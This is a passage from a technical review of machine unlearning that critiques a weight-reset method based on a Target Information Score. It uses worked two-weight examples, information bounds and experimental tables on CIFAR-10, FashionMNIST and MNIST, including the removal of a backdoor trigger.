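| CIFAR-10 | Random | 39.5% | 12.2 | 5.5% |
| FashionMNIST | Random | 36.8% | 24.8 | 6.8% |

For FashionMNIST divided at random, the range within one standard deviation of the average removal percentage is about 12% to 62%, so the average in the table could easily be far from the best setting for a particular network.

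The researchers picked each setting by plotting relative accuracy against the forgetting score and choosing the point closest to (1, 1), where the retrained model lies. For example, a setting with a relative accuracy of 0.8 and a forgetting score of 0.85 would be 0.25 away, so it would be chosen over one with a relative accuracy of 0.95 and a forgetting score of 0.6, which would be about 0.40 away. This method treats a loss of accuracy and a failure to forget as equally bad, which a hospital with a legal duty to erase data might not accept.

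The larger problem is that both figures require a retrained model, and an operator who had one would use it instead. The procedure is reasonable for finding out how well the method can do, but it gives the results an advantage that a real user would not have. The spread of the settings suggests that the researchers chose a new setting for each of the 20 runs, using the same measurements they reported. A setting fixed in advance would probably have done worse on average.

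Before anyone requests a deletion, the operator could instead retrain once without a chosen client and find the best removal percentage. Later requests would use the same percentage, so one retraining would serve many deletions. However, the variation in the table suggests that the best percentage for one client's data may not suit another's.

The operator could also aim for a result that is predictable without retraining. If a client held the only examples of a class, a retrained model would never give that class as its answer, so the target accuracy on it is zero. If the clients' data are random samples from the same source, the retrained model should be about as accurate on the forgotten images as on test images. The target is harder to predict when classes are unevenly divided among clients, because a departing client may take away most of the examples of some classes. In that experiment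 on CIFAR-10, the retrained model was right on 62.8% of the forgotten images and 70.7% of the test images. An operator who stopped resetting when accuracy on the forgotten images fell to the test accuracy would have stopped too early.

A membership inference accuracy of 50% can also mislead as a universal target. On FashionMNIST, the attack was right 55.4% of the time even against the retrained model, so reaching 50% would have meant changing the network more than retraining does. Any target of this kind concerns only the network's outputs, and the operator would be choosing the smallest reset that hides the data from one particular test.

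Other rules set the reset share from the weights themselves. Wei and colleagues propose basing it on the proportion of weights that are redundant for the retained data, which an operator can estimate without retraining. They found that the right share depends heavily on the task. They reset 30% or 40% of the weights for CIFAR-10, depending on how they divided the images, but 80% or 85% for CIFAR-100. They attribute the higher figures to data augmentation (training on altered copies of each image), which they think concentrates what the network learns in fewer weights.

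For the TIS, the closest equivalent would be a fixed cut-off, such as resetting every weight for which the forgotten data supply more than half the curvature. If those data are a fifth of the total, the cut-off is a score of 6.25, which two of the ten weights in the example layer exceed. The number of resets would then vary from layer to layer with the forgotten data's apparent effect, and a layer with no distinctive trace of those data would have no weights reset. But the choice of one half is still arbitrary, and the method would have all the weaknesses of the score.

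Deletion by Example Localization, another method that changes only selected weights, uses fixed budgets of 20% and 30% of the network. A fixed budget makes methods easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether enough weights have been changed. Only a proven bound on the remaining influence could show that, and Balordi leaves such guarantees to future work, along with automatic tuning of the removal percentage.

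### How long unlearning takes

Papers on unlearning report speed as a ratio, but they define it in opposite ways. In their October version, Balordi and colleagues divide unlearning time by retraining time, so lower is better. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026), which presents another federated method based on the Hessian, divides retraining time by unlearning time, so higher is better. A ratio of 0.3 under the October definition means unlearning took less than a third as long as retraining, but under the other definition it means unlearning took more than three times as long.

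The October version reports 191 seconds for unlearning on CIFAR-10 and 651 seconds for retraining, a ratio of 0.29. On FashionMNIST the times were 229 and 778 seconds, almost the same ratio. These figures exclude the retraining epoch. *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* instead divides retraining time by unlearning time, which gives a speedup of about 3.4 here, and reports 47.75 for its own method. The experiments used different networks and equipment, so the gap is weak evidence of which method is faster on the same task.

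The August version was slower than retraining. Balordi and colleagues calculated that on a ResNet18 it would take as long as 113 to 117 epochs of retraining. This break-even point is more informative than a ratio of the two times, because retraining time depends on how many epochs the original training lasted and unlearning time doesn't. In the October experiments, 40 epochs took 651 seconds on CIFAR-10, or about 16 seconds each. At that rate, unlearning took as long as roughly 12 epochs, about a tenth of the August figure.

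The difference of a hundred epochs is more likely to come from a faster way of computing the curvatures than from leaving out one epoch of retraining. If an epoch with TRIM took about as long as an ordinary one, adding it back would raise the October ratio only from 0.29 to about 0.32.

That calculation still takes most of the time. Balordi and colleagues describe the time per batch as a small multiple of an ordinary backward pass, but their timings suggest a larger one. With five equal clients, a curvature pass covers a quarter more data than an epoch of retraining without one of them. Allowing for that, each batch took roughly nine times as long as a batch in training. An exact Gauss–Newton diagonal on a ten-class problem should take about that long, because the program has to send one set of values back through the network for each class. On a problem with 1,000 classes, the exact calculation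 could take far longer, and the random approximation would be hard to avoid.

The reported times also exclude the time needed to choose the removal percentage. The paper's selection rule requires a retrained model, so following it on CIFAR-10 would take 651 seconds for retraining and 191 for unlearning, 29% more than retraining alone. Unlearning therefore saves time only if the percentage can be chosen without a retrained model.

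Further training also adds to the time that rival methods take. Wei and colleagues needed about half the retraining time when they reset 40% of the weights, and nearly all of it when they reset 60% or more, because the network then had to relearn so much.

Resetting by TIS saves the most time on networks that trained for many epochs. If unlearning took as long as 12 epochs of training, it would take about a tenth as long as retraining a network that trained for 120 epochs, but twice as long as retraining one that trained for six. Large language models often see most of their training text only once, so even if a curvature pass took only as much compute as ordinary training, the method would save nothing unless the operator estimated the curvatures from a small sample of the data.

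## Why the weights left in place can still carry the forgotten data

In a footnote to the August 2025 version of their paper, Balordi and colleagues acknowledge that the forgotten data's influence could leak from the weights they do not reset. Those weights also help shape the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of all the weights. The October account of the method omits the footnote, perhaps because the October procedure no longer retrains the reset weights by default.

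The forgotten data can still influence the model whether or not the reset weights are retrained. A weight left in place keeps whatever shift the forgotten data gave it. If the operator retrains the reset weights, they adapt to the shifted weights around them and can regain some of what the reset removed. The choice of which weights to reset also depends on the forgotten data, so the pattern of resets itself carries information about that data.

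In the CIFAR-10 experiment where each client had an exclusive class, the average removal percentage was 29.5%, so even by the paper's own measure, about 70% of the total score remained in the network. By the Cramér–Rao bound, cutting an attacker's information to 70.5% of its original value raises her minimum standard error by only about 19%. An attacker with a standard error of 0.1 before the reset would have one of about 0.12 afterwards, and could still easily tell 0 from 1.

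Anyone with copies of the network from before training and after the reset can see which weights were reset, because those weights exactly equal their initial values. The clients received the initial values when training began. If the operator has retrained the reset weights, a client that kept the trained network can still find them by checking which weights changed. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 weights from a layer of 1,000, so the pattern of resets in that layer could hold up to 282 bits of information. When the forgotten data are a client's whole dataset, probably only a small part of this information concerns individual images, because the curvatures are averaged over thousands of examples (they aren't when the request is to forget a single image).

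### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and its loss on the retained data is ½*w*ᵀ*Aw* = *w*₁² + *w*₁*w*₂ + *w*₂², where *A* has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each weight has a curvature of 2. The off-diagonal entry, 1, is their cross-curvature, which measures how much a change in one weight alters the slope for the other. The retained loss is lowest at (0, 0), so those are the retrained model's weights.

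Let the loss on the forgotten data be 2(*w*₁ − 3)², which does not depend on *w*₂ at all. If the two groups of data are equally large, training on both minimises the sum of the two losses. Setting the slopes to zero gives

6*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 12 and *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 0,

so training ends at *w*₁ = 24/11 and *w*₂ = −12/11. The forgotten data have moved *w*₂ by more than 1, even though their loss doesn't depend on it. They pulled *w*₁ towards 3, and the retained loss then pulled *w*₂ the other way to compensate.

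The Target Information Score does not capture this. For *w*₁, the curvature is 4 on the forgotten data and 3 on average over all the data, so its score is (4/3)², or about 1.78. For *w*₂, the curvatures are 0 and 1, so its score is 0. Resetting *w*₁ therefore removes 100% of the score. The table shows the network from this reset onward, with *w*₁ returned to its initial value of 0.

| Stage | *w*₁ | *w*₂ | Loss on retained data | Loss on forgotten data |
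|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 2.18 | −1.09 | 3.57 | 1.34 |
| After resetting *w*₁ | 0 | −1.09 | 1.19 | 18 |
| After retraining *w*₁ alone | 0.55 | −1.09 | 0.89 | 12.05 |
| Retrained model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Immediately after the reset, the loss on the forgotten data is 18, the same as in the retrained model, so a test of the network's outputs on those data would reveal nothing wrong. But someone who could see the weights and knew the retained loss could undo the reset exactly. The retained loss alone had determined *w*₂ during training, by requiring *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 0. Since *w*₂ = −12/11, the erased value of *w*₁ must have been 24/11.

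Retraining then restores part of the fit to the forgotten data. With *w*₂ frozen at −12/11, the retained loss is lowest at *w*₁ = 6/11, and the loss on the forgotten data falls from 18 to 12.05. The original network had reduced it to 1.34, so about 36% of the original fit returns, although the retraining used no forgotten data. The initial value of 0 makes the reset look better because it happens to be the fully retrained value too. It doesn't affect this result, since retraining *w*₁ to convergence ends at 6/11 from any starting value. A single epoch, as in the paper's experiments, might cover only part of the distance. Training both weights on the retained data would reach (0, 0) and remove the influence completely.

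*w*₂ scores zero because the score uses only the diagonal of the Hessian. Adding the missing term for the shift in the minimum would not help while the Hessian stays diagonal, because that term depends on the forgotten data's gradient for *w*₂, which is also zero. Before they simplify, Balordi and colleagues write the displacement of the minimum as minus the full inverse Hessian times the gradient of the change in the loss. In the example, removing the forgotten data's loss adds (12, 0) to the gradient at the new minimum. The full formula then moves the weights by (−24/11, 12/11), which gives exactly the retrained model's weights. With only the diagonal, it moves *w*₁ by −2 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged.

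Balordi and colleagues criticise most earlier methods for masking or perturbing weights because they miss complex dependencies. Their own score misses this one.

### The general rule

The same calculation works for any number of weights if the retained loss is quadratic. Call the reset weights *R* and the frozen weights *F*, and let *e* be each weight's error, meaning its distance from the value it would have in the retrained model. The slope of the retained loss with respect to the reset weights is *A*_RR *e*_R + *A*_RF *e*_F, where *A*_RR is the curvature among the reset weights and *A*_RF is the cross-curvature between the two groups. Retraining the reset weights brings this slope to zero, so they end with an error of

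*e*_R = −*A*_RR⁻¹ *A*_RF *e*_F.

In the example, this is −(1/2) × 1 × (−12/11), or 6/11. The formula does not include the initial values, so if retraining runs to convergence, what remains in the reset weights depends only on the frozen weights' errors and the retained data's curvature.

The frozen weights pass no error to the reset weights if the two groups have no cross-curvature, or if the contributions from different frozen weights cancel. Cancellation matters because there are so many frozen weights, 19 for every reset one if the operator resets 5% of a layer. Suppose a reset weight has a curvature of 2, and each of its 19 frozen neighbours has an error of 0.05 and a cross-curvature of 0.1 with it. If the errors all have the same sign, the reset weight is off by about 0.048, almost as much as each neighbour. If their signs are random, the typical error is about 0.011. The forgotten data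 shifted all these weights together during training, so there is no reason to expect their errors to be independent.

Substituting the reset weights' error back into the retained loss gives the damage that remains after retraining:

½ *e*_Fᵀ (*A*_FF − *A*_FR *A*_RR⁻¹ *A*_RF) *e*_F.

This is 0.89 in the example. The subtracted term is the damage that the reset weights have compensated for. The better they compensate, the less the leftover errors lower performance on the retained data, so an operator watching retained accuracy gets less warning. Compensating also moves the reset weights back towards the values that accompanied those errors in the original network.

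### When training every weight is not enough

In the two-weight example, the retained data determine both weights, so ordinary training on those data eventually removes every error. Real networks usually have far more weights than the data can determine, so the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss on the retained data.

Suppose we change the retained loss in the example to ½(*w*₁ + *w*₂)² and keep the forgotten loss as 2(*w*₁ − 3)². Any pair of weights that adds up to zero now fits the retained data perfectly. Training on all the data ends at (3, −3), where both losses are zero. Training on the retained data alone from (0, 0) leaves the weights unchanged, because the retained loss is already zero there, so the retrained model has a forgotten loss of 18.

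*w*₁ again has all of the score. Resetting it to 0 gives (0, −3), and retraining it with *w*₂ frozen takes it back to 3. The forgotten loss returns to zero, so the reset has achieved nothing. Training both weights does better but does not reach the retrained model. The two weights have the same slope and move by equal amounts, so they stop at (1.5, −1.5). The retained loss is zero there, so further training on the retained data will not move them. The forgotten loss is 4.5, which means three quarters of the fit has returned.

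This also weakens the argument that the score can ignore the shift in the minimum when a network fits its training data almost perfectly. At (3, −3) the forgotten data's gradient is zero, and reducing their weight in the loss from 1 to 0.5, or even 0.01, does not move the minimum. The network's weights can settle elsewhere only if those data are removed entirely, and the outcome then depends on where training starts. A calculation based on small changes near a weight of 1 cannot detect this, even if it uses the whole Hessian.

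Experiments on trained networks also support this. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) tested continuing to train whole networks on the retained data, with a slightly raised learning rate. On CIFAR-10, a retrained model misclassified 19.3% of 100 forgotten images, but the further-trained network still misclassified none of them. When the forgotten data were an entire CIFAR-10 class, the retrained model got every image wrong, and the further-trained network got only 10% wrong. The original networks already made no errors on the retained data, so their gradients on those data were probably small and changed the weights little. Resetting weights first at least raises the retained loss, which gives later training something to correct.

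Even where training on the retained data moves a weight towards its retrained value, it can move the weight too slowly to get it close. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Balordi and colleagues, one epoch with five equal clients is about 260 steps per client. At their step size and momentum, that many steps would almost eliminate an error in a direction with a curvature of 1, but would leave about 97% of an error in a direction with a curvature of 0.001.

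Networks such as ResNet18 also normally contain running averages that are not weights. These averages record the typical size of the signals inside the network during training, and they are computed from every training image, including the forgotten ones. They have no score, so resetting weights does not change them. Further training on retained data gradually replaces them if the operator lets them update.

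### Why some solutions are hard to leave

Researchers often use "basin" for the region around a solution from which training returns to it. In *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, Chang and Khanna (2026) analysed when a common unlearning procedure escapes such a region. The procedure takes steps meant to lower the loss on the retained data while raising it on the forgotten data. Near the trained solution, they approximate each step as a matrix multiplying the network's current displacement from that solution. If repeated steps shrink the displacement, the network returns to the trained solution and unlearning fails, but if the displacement grows without limit, the network escapes.

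The outcome depends partly on a quantity called coherence, which measures how much different examples curve the loss in the same directions. For two examples with Hessians *H*₁ and *H*₂, the basic quantity is the square root of the trace of *H*₁*H*₂, where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. When retained and forgotten examples are highly coherent, lowering the loss on the retained examples and raising it on the forgotten ones produce opposing steps that largely cancel, so the network barely changes.

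The diagonals alone cannot show this. Suppose *H*₁ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), and *H*₂ has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both have the diagonal (1, 1), so the Target Information Score would not distinguish them. But the coherence entry is 2 for two examples that both have the Hessian *H*₁, and 0 for one example with *H*₁ and another with *H*₂. In the second case, moving both weights equally would change the network's answer only on the *H*₁ example, and moving them by the same amount in opposite directions would change it only on the *H*₂ example.

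Chang and Khanna prove that the procedure escapes if

λ ≥ √2 σ / (η [(1 − α) *n*_f √(*n*_r/*B* − 1) + α *n*_r √(*n*_f/*B* − 1)]).

Here λ is the largest curvature of a weighted mixture of the two groups' Hessians, σ is the overall coherence, η is the step size, α is the weight given to forgetting, *B* is the batch size, and *n*_r and *n*_f are the numbers of retained and forgotten examples. With 50 examples in each group, α = 0.1, η = 1, λ = 2 and batches of ten, the formula guarantees escape when σ is below about 141. With batches of 50, the denominator is zero and the formula never guarantees escape, because there is no random variation between batches to drive the network out. In simulations with constructed Hessians, the predicted boundary was close to the observed one, especially for batches of ten or more.

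They also argue that memorised data are easier to forget, since memorised details differ from example to example and so lower the coherence. Their proof is fairly weak because it compares upper bounds on coherence for data with very little shared signal and data with a great deal of it, and those bounds differ by at most a factor of two.

The experimental support is mixed. The experiment used a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with three levels of added noise, because noisier images should force more memorisation. After 450 steps of unlearning a tenth of the training set, the average loss on the forgotten images was 2.5, 2.9 and 5.6 as the noise increased. The noisiest case stands out, but the first two are hard to tell apart because their standard deviations are 2.3 and 1.3.

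A network can also escape the old solution without reaching the retrained model. Random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of about 2.3, so a network with a loss of 5.6 does much worse than guessing, while a retrained model should do better than guessing.

The theorem does not cover resets, which move the network in a single jump instead of many small steps, but its assumptions still help explain what happens afterwards. If the jump lands inside the old basin, training on the retained data pulls the network back towards the old solution, and nothing in that training pushes it away from the forgotten data. Freezing more than 90% of the weights at their trained values makes this more likely, at least in the directions that involve the frozen weights. Resetting more of the network should make it easier to leave the basin, but would also erase more of what the network learned from the retained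 data.

### How influence persists through later training

In *DeepObliviate*, He, Meng and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to track one example's influence over the course of training. They divided the training data into blocks, trained on them in sequence, and saved the network after each. They then deleted an example, retrained from the block that had contained it, and compared how each later block changed the original and the retrained network. They call the difference between the two changes, added up over all the weights, the temporal residual memory.

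On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, this difference dropped sharply over the first few blocks, fell more slowly, and then levelled off with small fluctuations. He and colleagues concluded that the deleted example eventually stops influencing the parameters, but their measure shows only that it stops causing new differences. Suppose a weight is 0.41 in the original network and 0.39 in the retrained one. If the next block adds 0.05 to both, the residual memory for that weight is zero, but the weights are now 0.46 and 0.44, still 0.02 apart. Elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge this, describing the remaining influence as "very small and basically unchanged".

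Their unlearning method stops retraining once the difference levels off, then adds to the retrained network all the changes that the original network went through afterwards. In the example, adding the original's later change of 0.05 to 0.39 gives the correct 0.44. For a single MNIST image, this was about 45 times faster than full retraining, and the resulting network gave the same answer as the fully retrained one on at least 99.9% of test images. Because the operator saved the intermediate networks, the method can correct every weight, including those that the deleted image barely affected. Resetting by score doesn't need these saved networks, but without them it has no record of how far each remaining weight has drifted.

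The curves from *DeepObliviate* are also a poor guide to how much influence would fade in ordinary training. In that paper's experiments, the deleted image appeared in only one block, and hundreds of blocks could follow it. Balordi and colleagues trained their ResNet18 for 40 epochs and included the forgotten data in every one, so the network was still training on those data in the final epoch.

When a language model learned the data makes a large difference to unlearning, as Yu, He and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. They fine-tuned copies of the same model on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied identical unlearning to the one that had taught the model to refuse unsafe requests. For a Llama model with a billion weights, one epoch of gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the refusals by 7.9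 when that dataset had come first, but by only 0.18 when it had come last. Recently learned material was the hardest to remove in most of their tests.

Yu and colleagues also proved that, in linear regression, gradient ascent on the forgotten data changes the weights only in directions that affect the model's predictions on those data. Any difference between two models in the other directions stays unchanged. The weight *w*₂ in the example above is in one of these other directions. Their impossibility theorem covers only methods that rely on the forgotten data's gradients, so it does not apply to resetting by score, which also uses the retained data's curvature. But the score has the same limitation, because it is zero for any weight that does not affect the loss on the forgotten data.

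### What a guarantee would need

A guarantee has to limit what anyone could learn from the unlearned network, whichever test they use. Golatkar and colleagues gave an early limit of this kind for deep networks. They compare the distribution of unlearned weights with that of weights from networks that never used the forgotten data, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. They show that this divergence is an upper limit on the information about the forgotten data that any function of the weights can extract, including the network's outputs and any membership test.

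Calculating the divergence directly would require knowing every network that training could produce. They get round this by comparing pairs of networks trained from the same random seed, one with the forgotten data and one without, and adding Gaussian noise to the weights. If the noise has the same variance *s*² for every weight, the information that remains is at most

(average squared distance between the two networks' weights) / (2*s*²).

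The bound is in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In the first two-weight example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a bound of about 298 nats for the original network and 60 after resetting *w*₁. If the operator retrains *w*₁ before adding the noise, the bound rises to 74, because *w*₁ has moved away from its retrained value again. If the operator adds the noise first, retraining cannot raise the bound above 60, because computing on the noisy weights without using the forgotten data cannot add information about that data.

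A bound of 60 nats is still far too high to rule out a membership attack, because whether training used a dataset is a yes-or-no question whose answer contains at most 0.69 nats. Lowering the bound to 0.1 nats would require noise with a standard deviation of about 2.4, which would raise the retained loss by about 12 on average and make the network useless. Without noise, the bound is infinite if any weight differs from its retrained value.

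The figures for real networks were also large. After Golatkar and colleagues added noise to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images, their bound was about 33,000 nats, or 334 per image. That is roughly 2% of the size of an uncompressed image, so the bound limits how completely anyone could reconstruct all 100 images, but it is too large to usefully limit inferences about whether an image was in the training data. The noise also raised the error on test images from 14.4% to 19.8%.

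For a quadratic loss, Golatkar and colleagues prove that one Newton step removes all the information. The step subtracts the inverse Hessian of the retained loss times its gradient, and in the first two-weight example it reaches (0, 0). In their experiments, however, the diagonal of the Hessian was too crude for this step, so they used it only to decide how much noise to add to each weight. In the example, the retained loss has a gradient of (36/11, 0) at the trained solution, so a Newton step with only the diagonal moves *w*₁ to 6/11 and leaves *w*₂ at −12/11, the same point reached by resetting and retraining *w*₁. A few months later, *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) gave a bound on how much an attacker can learn per query in the narrower case where she sees only the network's outputs.

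More recent work has produced usable guarantees for neural networks, mostly by adding noise during further training. *SoK* (2026), a review of the field, describes how clipping gradients and taking enough noisy steps on the retained data can bound how much the model differs from a reference model. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025), the operator continues such steps until they meet a chosen (ε, δ) guarantee, then trains normally on the retained data to recover accuracy. One of the paper's test networks had only about 4,000 weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) stresses that "certified" means close to a reference distribution based on the retained data, not able to pass a particular audit.

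Resetting by score offers no guarantee of this kind. When the (ε, δ) condition compares weights, resetting fails it outright. A network that has just had 5% of its weights reset always has at least 4% of its weights exactly equal to their initial values, and an ordinary retrained network almost never does. For the set of networks with this property, the inequality can therefore hold only if δ is practically 1. Golatkar and colleagues' definition avoids this objection by letting the operator alter the reference network too, for example by resetting some of its weights, as long as the alteration does not use the forgotten data. But the score uses those data to choose which weights to reset, and the weights left in place would still differ between the two networks. Random variation between training runs might hide some of that difference, but someone would have to prove how much.

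Mercuri and colleagues define an unlearning algorithm as a procedure for updating the model and a certificate with verifiable claims about what the update removed. They consider experimental results alone insufficient for a certificate because the data are often sensitive. Under this definition, resetting weights by score supplies the update but not the certificate.

Resetting the most informative weights could still be a useful first step for a certified method. In the first two-weight example, resetting *w*₁ reduces the squared distance to the retrained model by a factor of five, so the operator could reach the same bound with a fifth of the noise variance. But to choose the amount of noise, the operator would need a limit on the remaining distance. The score cannot provide one, because all of that distance comes from *w*₂, which scores zero.

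## How reset models compare with models retrained without the data

The two versions of the paper report quite different results for how close a reset network comes to one retrained without the data. In the August version, Balordi and colleagues retrained the reset weights for one epoch, and the results were close to the retrained network's on most measures. In the October version, they reported results for the reset alone, after which the network lost much of its accuracy. In one October test, the reset network had a high forgetting score despite differing greatly from the retrained network.

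### How the experiments work

In the October experiments by Balordi and colleagues, five clients train a network together and one then leaves. The data come from MNIST, FashionMNIST or CIFAR-10, with 70% of the images used for training and 30% for testing. The researchers divided the training images among the clients in three ways and ran each experiment 20 times.

- In the random split, every client gets a similar mixture of classes. The paper mentions ten subsets here but five clients everywhere else, so the departing client had either a tenth or a fifth of the data.
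- In the exclusive-class split, all five clients share five of the classes equally, and each of the other five classes goes entirely to one client.
- In the uneven split, a Dirichlet distribution (a standard way of drawing random proportions) sets each client's share of each class. One client might get 45% of the cats and 3% of the trucks.

The main measures are again relative accuracy and the forgetting score (the paper's "normalized test accuracy" and "normalized forgetting score"). The retrained network scores 1 on both. For the random split, the October version calculates the forgetting score from the accuracy of a membership inference attack instead of the network's accuracy on the forgotten data. On CIFAR-10, the reset lowered the attack's accuracy from 64.4% to 55.0% and retraining lowered it to 49.8%, so the reset scores 0.65.

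The forgetting score in the exclusive-class test ignores half of the departing client's data. The client holds all the images of one class and a fifth of the images in each of five shared classes, so half of its images come from the shared classes. The test must leave these out, because the retrained network gets none of the forgotten images right, and a network trained on the other clients' images of the shared classes would get some of them right.

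### Results with a retraining epoch

In the August version, Balordi and colleagues reset 40% of the weights in every layer. On CIFAR-10 with a random split, test accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. One epoch of retraining the reset weights raised it to 73.0%, against 77.7% for the network retrained without the forgotten images. The membership attack, which tries to tell forgotten images from test images, was then right 52.6% of the time, against 49.9% for the network retrained without the forgotten images.

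The fast recovery suggests that the reset made the network's knowledge unusable without destroying it. The 60% of weights that were not reset kept their trained values, and they became useful again once the reset weights adapted to them. Anything the retained weights had learned from the forgotten data also survived the reset. A new network trained for one epoch would be a good control for measuring how much of the 73.0% came from the retained weights.

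In the exclusive-class split, relative accuracy was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, 0.98 on FashionMNIST and 1 on MNIST, and the forgetting scores were 1.00, 0.98 and 1.00. On FashionMNIST, accuracy on the forgotten class varied between runs, averaging 2.4% with a standard deviation of 7.2 points, which is what would result if nine runs in ten ended at zero and the tenth at 24%. An operator who deletes a client's data only once could therefore get a much worse result than the average.

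There was little forgetting to measure in some of the August tests. On MNIST with a random split, the attack was right 50.8% of the time on the original network and 49.8% on the retrained one, so unlearning had a difference of only one percentage point to remove. The uncertainty in the forgetting score was 1.27, more than the full range from no forgetting to perfect forgetting. Balordi and colleagues say the result is not significant.

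### Results from the reset alone

The table gives the main October results, with standard deviations across the 20 runs in brackets.

| Dataset | Split | Original test accuracy | Retrained | Reset | Relative accuracy | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Exclusive class | 79.7% | 73.2% | 60.2% (6.1) | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| FashionMNIST | Exclusive class | 93.5% | 83.4% | 69.8% (13.4) | 0.84 | 0.88 |
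| CIFAR-10 | Uneven | 74.4% | 70.7% | 51.2% (9.4) | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| FashionMNIST | Uneven | 91.8% | 91.2% | 85.3% (2.9) | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 79.7% | 77.8% | 48.9% (5.3) | 0.63 | 0.65 (attack) |
| FashionMNIST | Random | 93.5% | 93.2% | 76.1% (6.2) | 0.82 | 0.88 (attack) |

The best result is on FashionMNIST with an uneven split, where the reset network came within six points of the retrained one. The worst is on CIFAR-10 with a random split, where retraining without the client lowered test accuracy by less than two points and the attack did no better than guessing. Resetting lowered accuracy by 31 points, and the attack was still right 55.0% of the time. A likely reason is that the loss has much the same curvature on a random sample of the data as on the rest. Most weights then have a Target Information Score close to 1, so their ranking depends largely on chance.

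On FashionMNIST with a random split, the attack was right 55.9% of the time after the reset and 55.4% after retraining, but the reset network was 17 points less accurate. General damage to a network can reduce the extra confidence that such attacks exploit, even if it removes nothing specific to the forgotten data.

On CIFAR-10 with a random split, the August procedure had higher test accuracy than the October one (73.0% against 48.9%) and resisted the attack better (52.6% against 55.0%, where lower is better). It reset about seven times as many weights and then repaired the damage. An operator who can still reach the remaining clients therefore has little reason to stop after the reset.

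### Removing a backdoor

Before unlearning, the backdoor made an MNIST network read every test digit with a white patch as a 9. In the August version, resetting 40% of each layer cut the backdoor's success rate to 0.11%, and the network read 60.2% of the patched digits correctly. After the retraining epoch, the reset network read 98.8% of them correctly, and the backdoor's success rate was 0.31%, compared with 0.13% for a network retrained without the poisoned data.

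The October version reports a success rate of 10.1% after the reset alone. This may be much higher than 0.31% because successes were counted differently. The October definition appears to include every test image with the patch, and about a tenth of MNIST digits really are nines. A network that ignored the patch and read every digit correctly would therefore score about 10%. A network that guessed at random would also score about 10%, so accuracy on the patched digits is needed to tell the two apart.

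Removing a backdoor is useful in itself, but probably easier than removing ordinary data. The white patch appears in none of the other clients' images, so the weights that respond to it should stand out, whereas a photograph of a cat has much more in common with other clients' photographs of cats.

### What a forgetting score of 0.90 can hide

On CIFAR-10 with an uneven split, the reset network had a forgetting score of 0.90, one of the highest in the October results. Its accuracy was close to the retrained network's on the forgotten images but not on the test images.

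| Network | Forgotten images | Test images | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.94% | 74.36% | +25.6 |
| Reset | 66.7% | 51.2% | +15.5 |
| Retrained | 62.8% | 70.7% | −7.9 |

The retrained network was less accurate on the departing client's images than on test images, whereas the reset network, like the original, was much more accurate on the client's images than on test images. The forgetting score doesn't show this difference because it leaves out test accuracy. Any fall in accuracy on the forgotten images counts as forgetting, even if the network has become worse at everything.

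Subtracting the fall in test accuracy roughly corrects for general damage to the model. The reset lowered accuracy by 33.2 points on the forgotten images and 23.1 points on the test images, so about 10 points of the fall were specific to the forgotten images. Retraining lowered accuracy by 37.1 and 3.7 points, a difference of about 33. By this measure, the reset achieved about 30% of the forgetting that retraining did, compared with 90% before the correction. The correction assumes that general damage affects both groups of images equally, which may not be true.

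Almost any way of damaging the network could produce a good forgetting score at some setting. Resetting more and more weights must eventually lower accuracy on the forgotten images from 99.9% to about 10%, and on the way it passes the retrained network's 62.8%, where the score is 1. The rule for choosing the removal percentage also favoured scores close to 1. The damage shows in the relative accuracy, which was 0.73 here.

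The client's mix of classes differed from the test set's, which could explain the gap of 15.5 points even if the network remembered no individual images. Suppose 70% of the client's images were ships, and the reset network recognised 75% of all ships but only 48.6% of everything else. Its test accuracy would be 51.2%, but it would get 67% of the client's images right even if it had never seen them. If the client's data were the reason the network still recognised ships so well after the reset, the client would still have influenced the network, but the influence would concern a class rather than specific photographs.

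The reset network's test accuracy also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, so the gap in any single run could have been much smaller or larger. The average over 20 runs is steadier, with a standard error of about 2.1 points for test accuracy. Comparing the forgotten images with test images in the same class proportions could separate the two explanations. If a gap remained, it would be good evidence that the network still recognised images from its training.

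### What matching outputs would establish

If a reset network's outputs differ from those of retrained networks by more than retrained networks differ from each other, the unlearning was not faithful. Matching average accuracy is weaker evidence that the unlearning was faithful, because a reset network and a retrained network could each classify 63 of 100 forgotten images correctly but both be right about only 26 of them. The retrained network might be right about the typical images, while the reset network is right about unusual images that it had memorised.

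The accuracy of a membership attack is also an average. An attacker who could identify 20 of 1,000 forgotten images with certainty, but had to guess about the other 980 and 1,000 test images, would be right only 50.5% of the time. Unlearning would appear to have succeeded, even though the attacker could still tell that 20 people's photographs had been used in training.

Even if a reset network's outputs matched those of a retrained network on every available image, its weights could still retain some influence from the removed data, as in the earlier example with two weights. Testing outputs can therefore detect remaining influence but cannot rule it out.

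### Earlier methods that shrink, mask or reset weights

Balordi and colleagues compared their method only with retraining and resetting random weights. Several earlier methods also score weights and change the highest-scoring ones, and experiments on those methods cover some cases that the October tests leave out.

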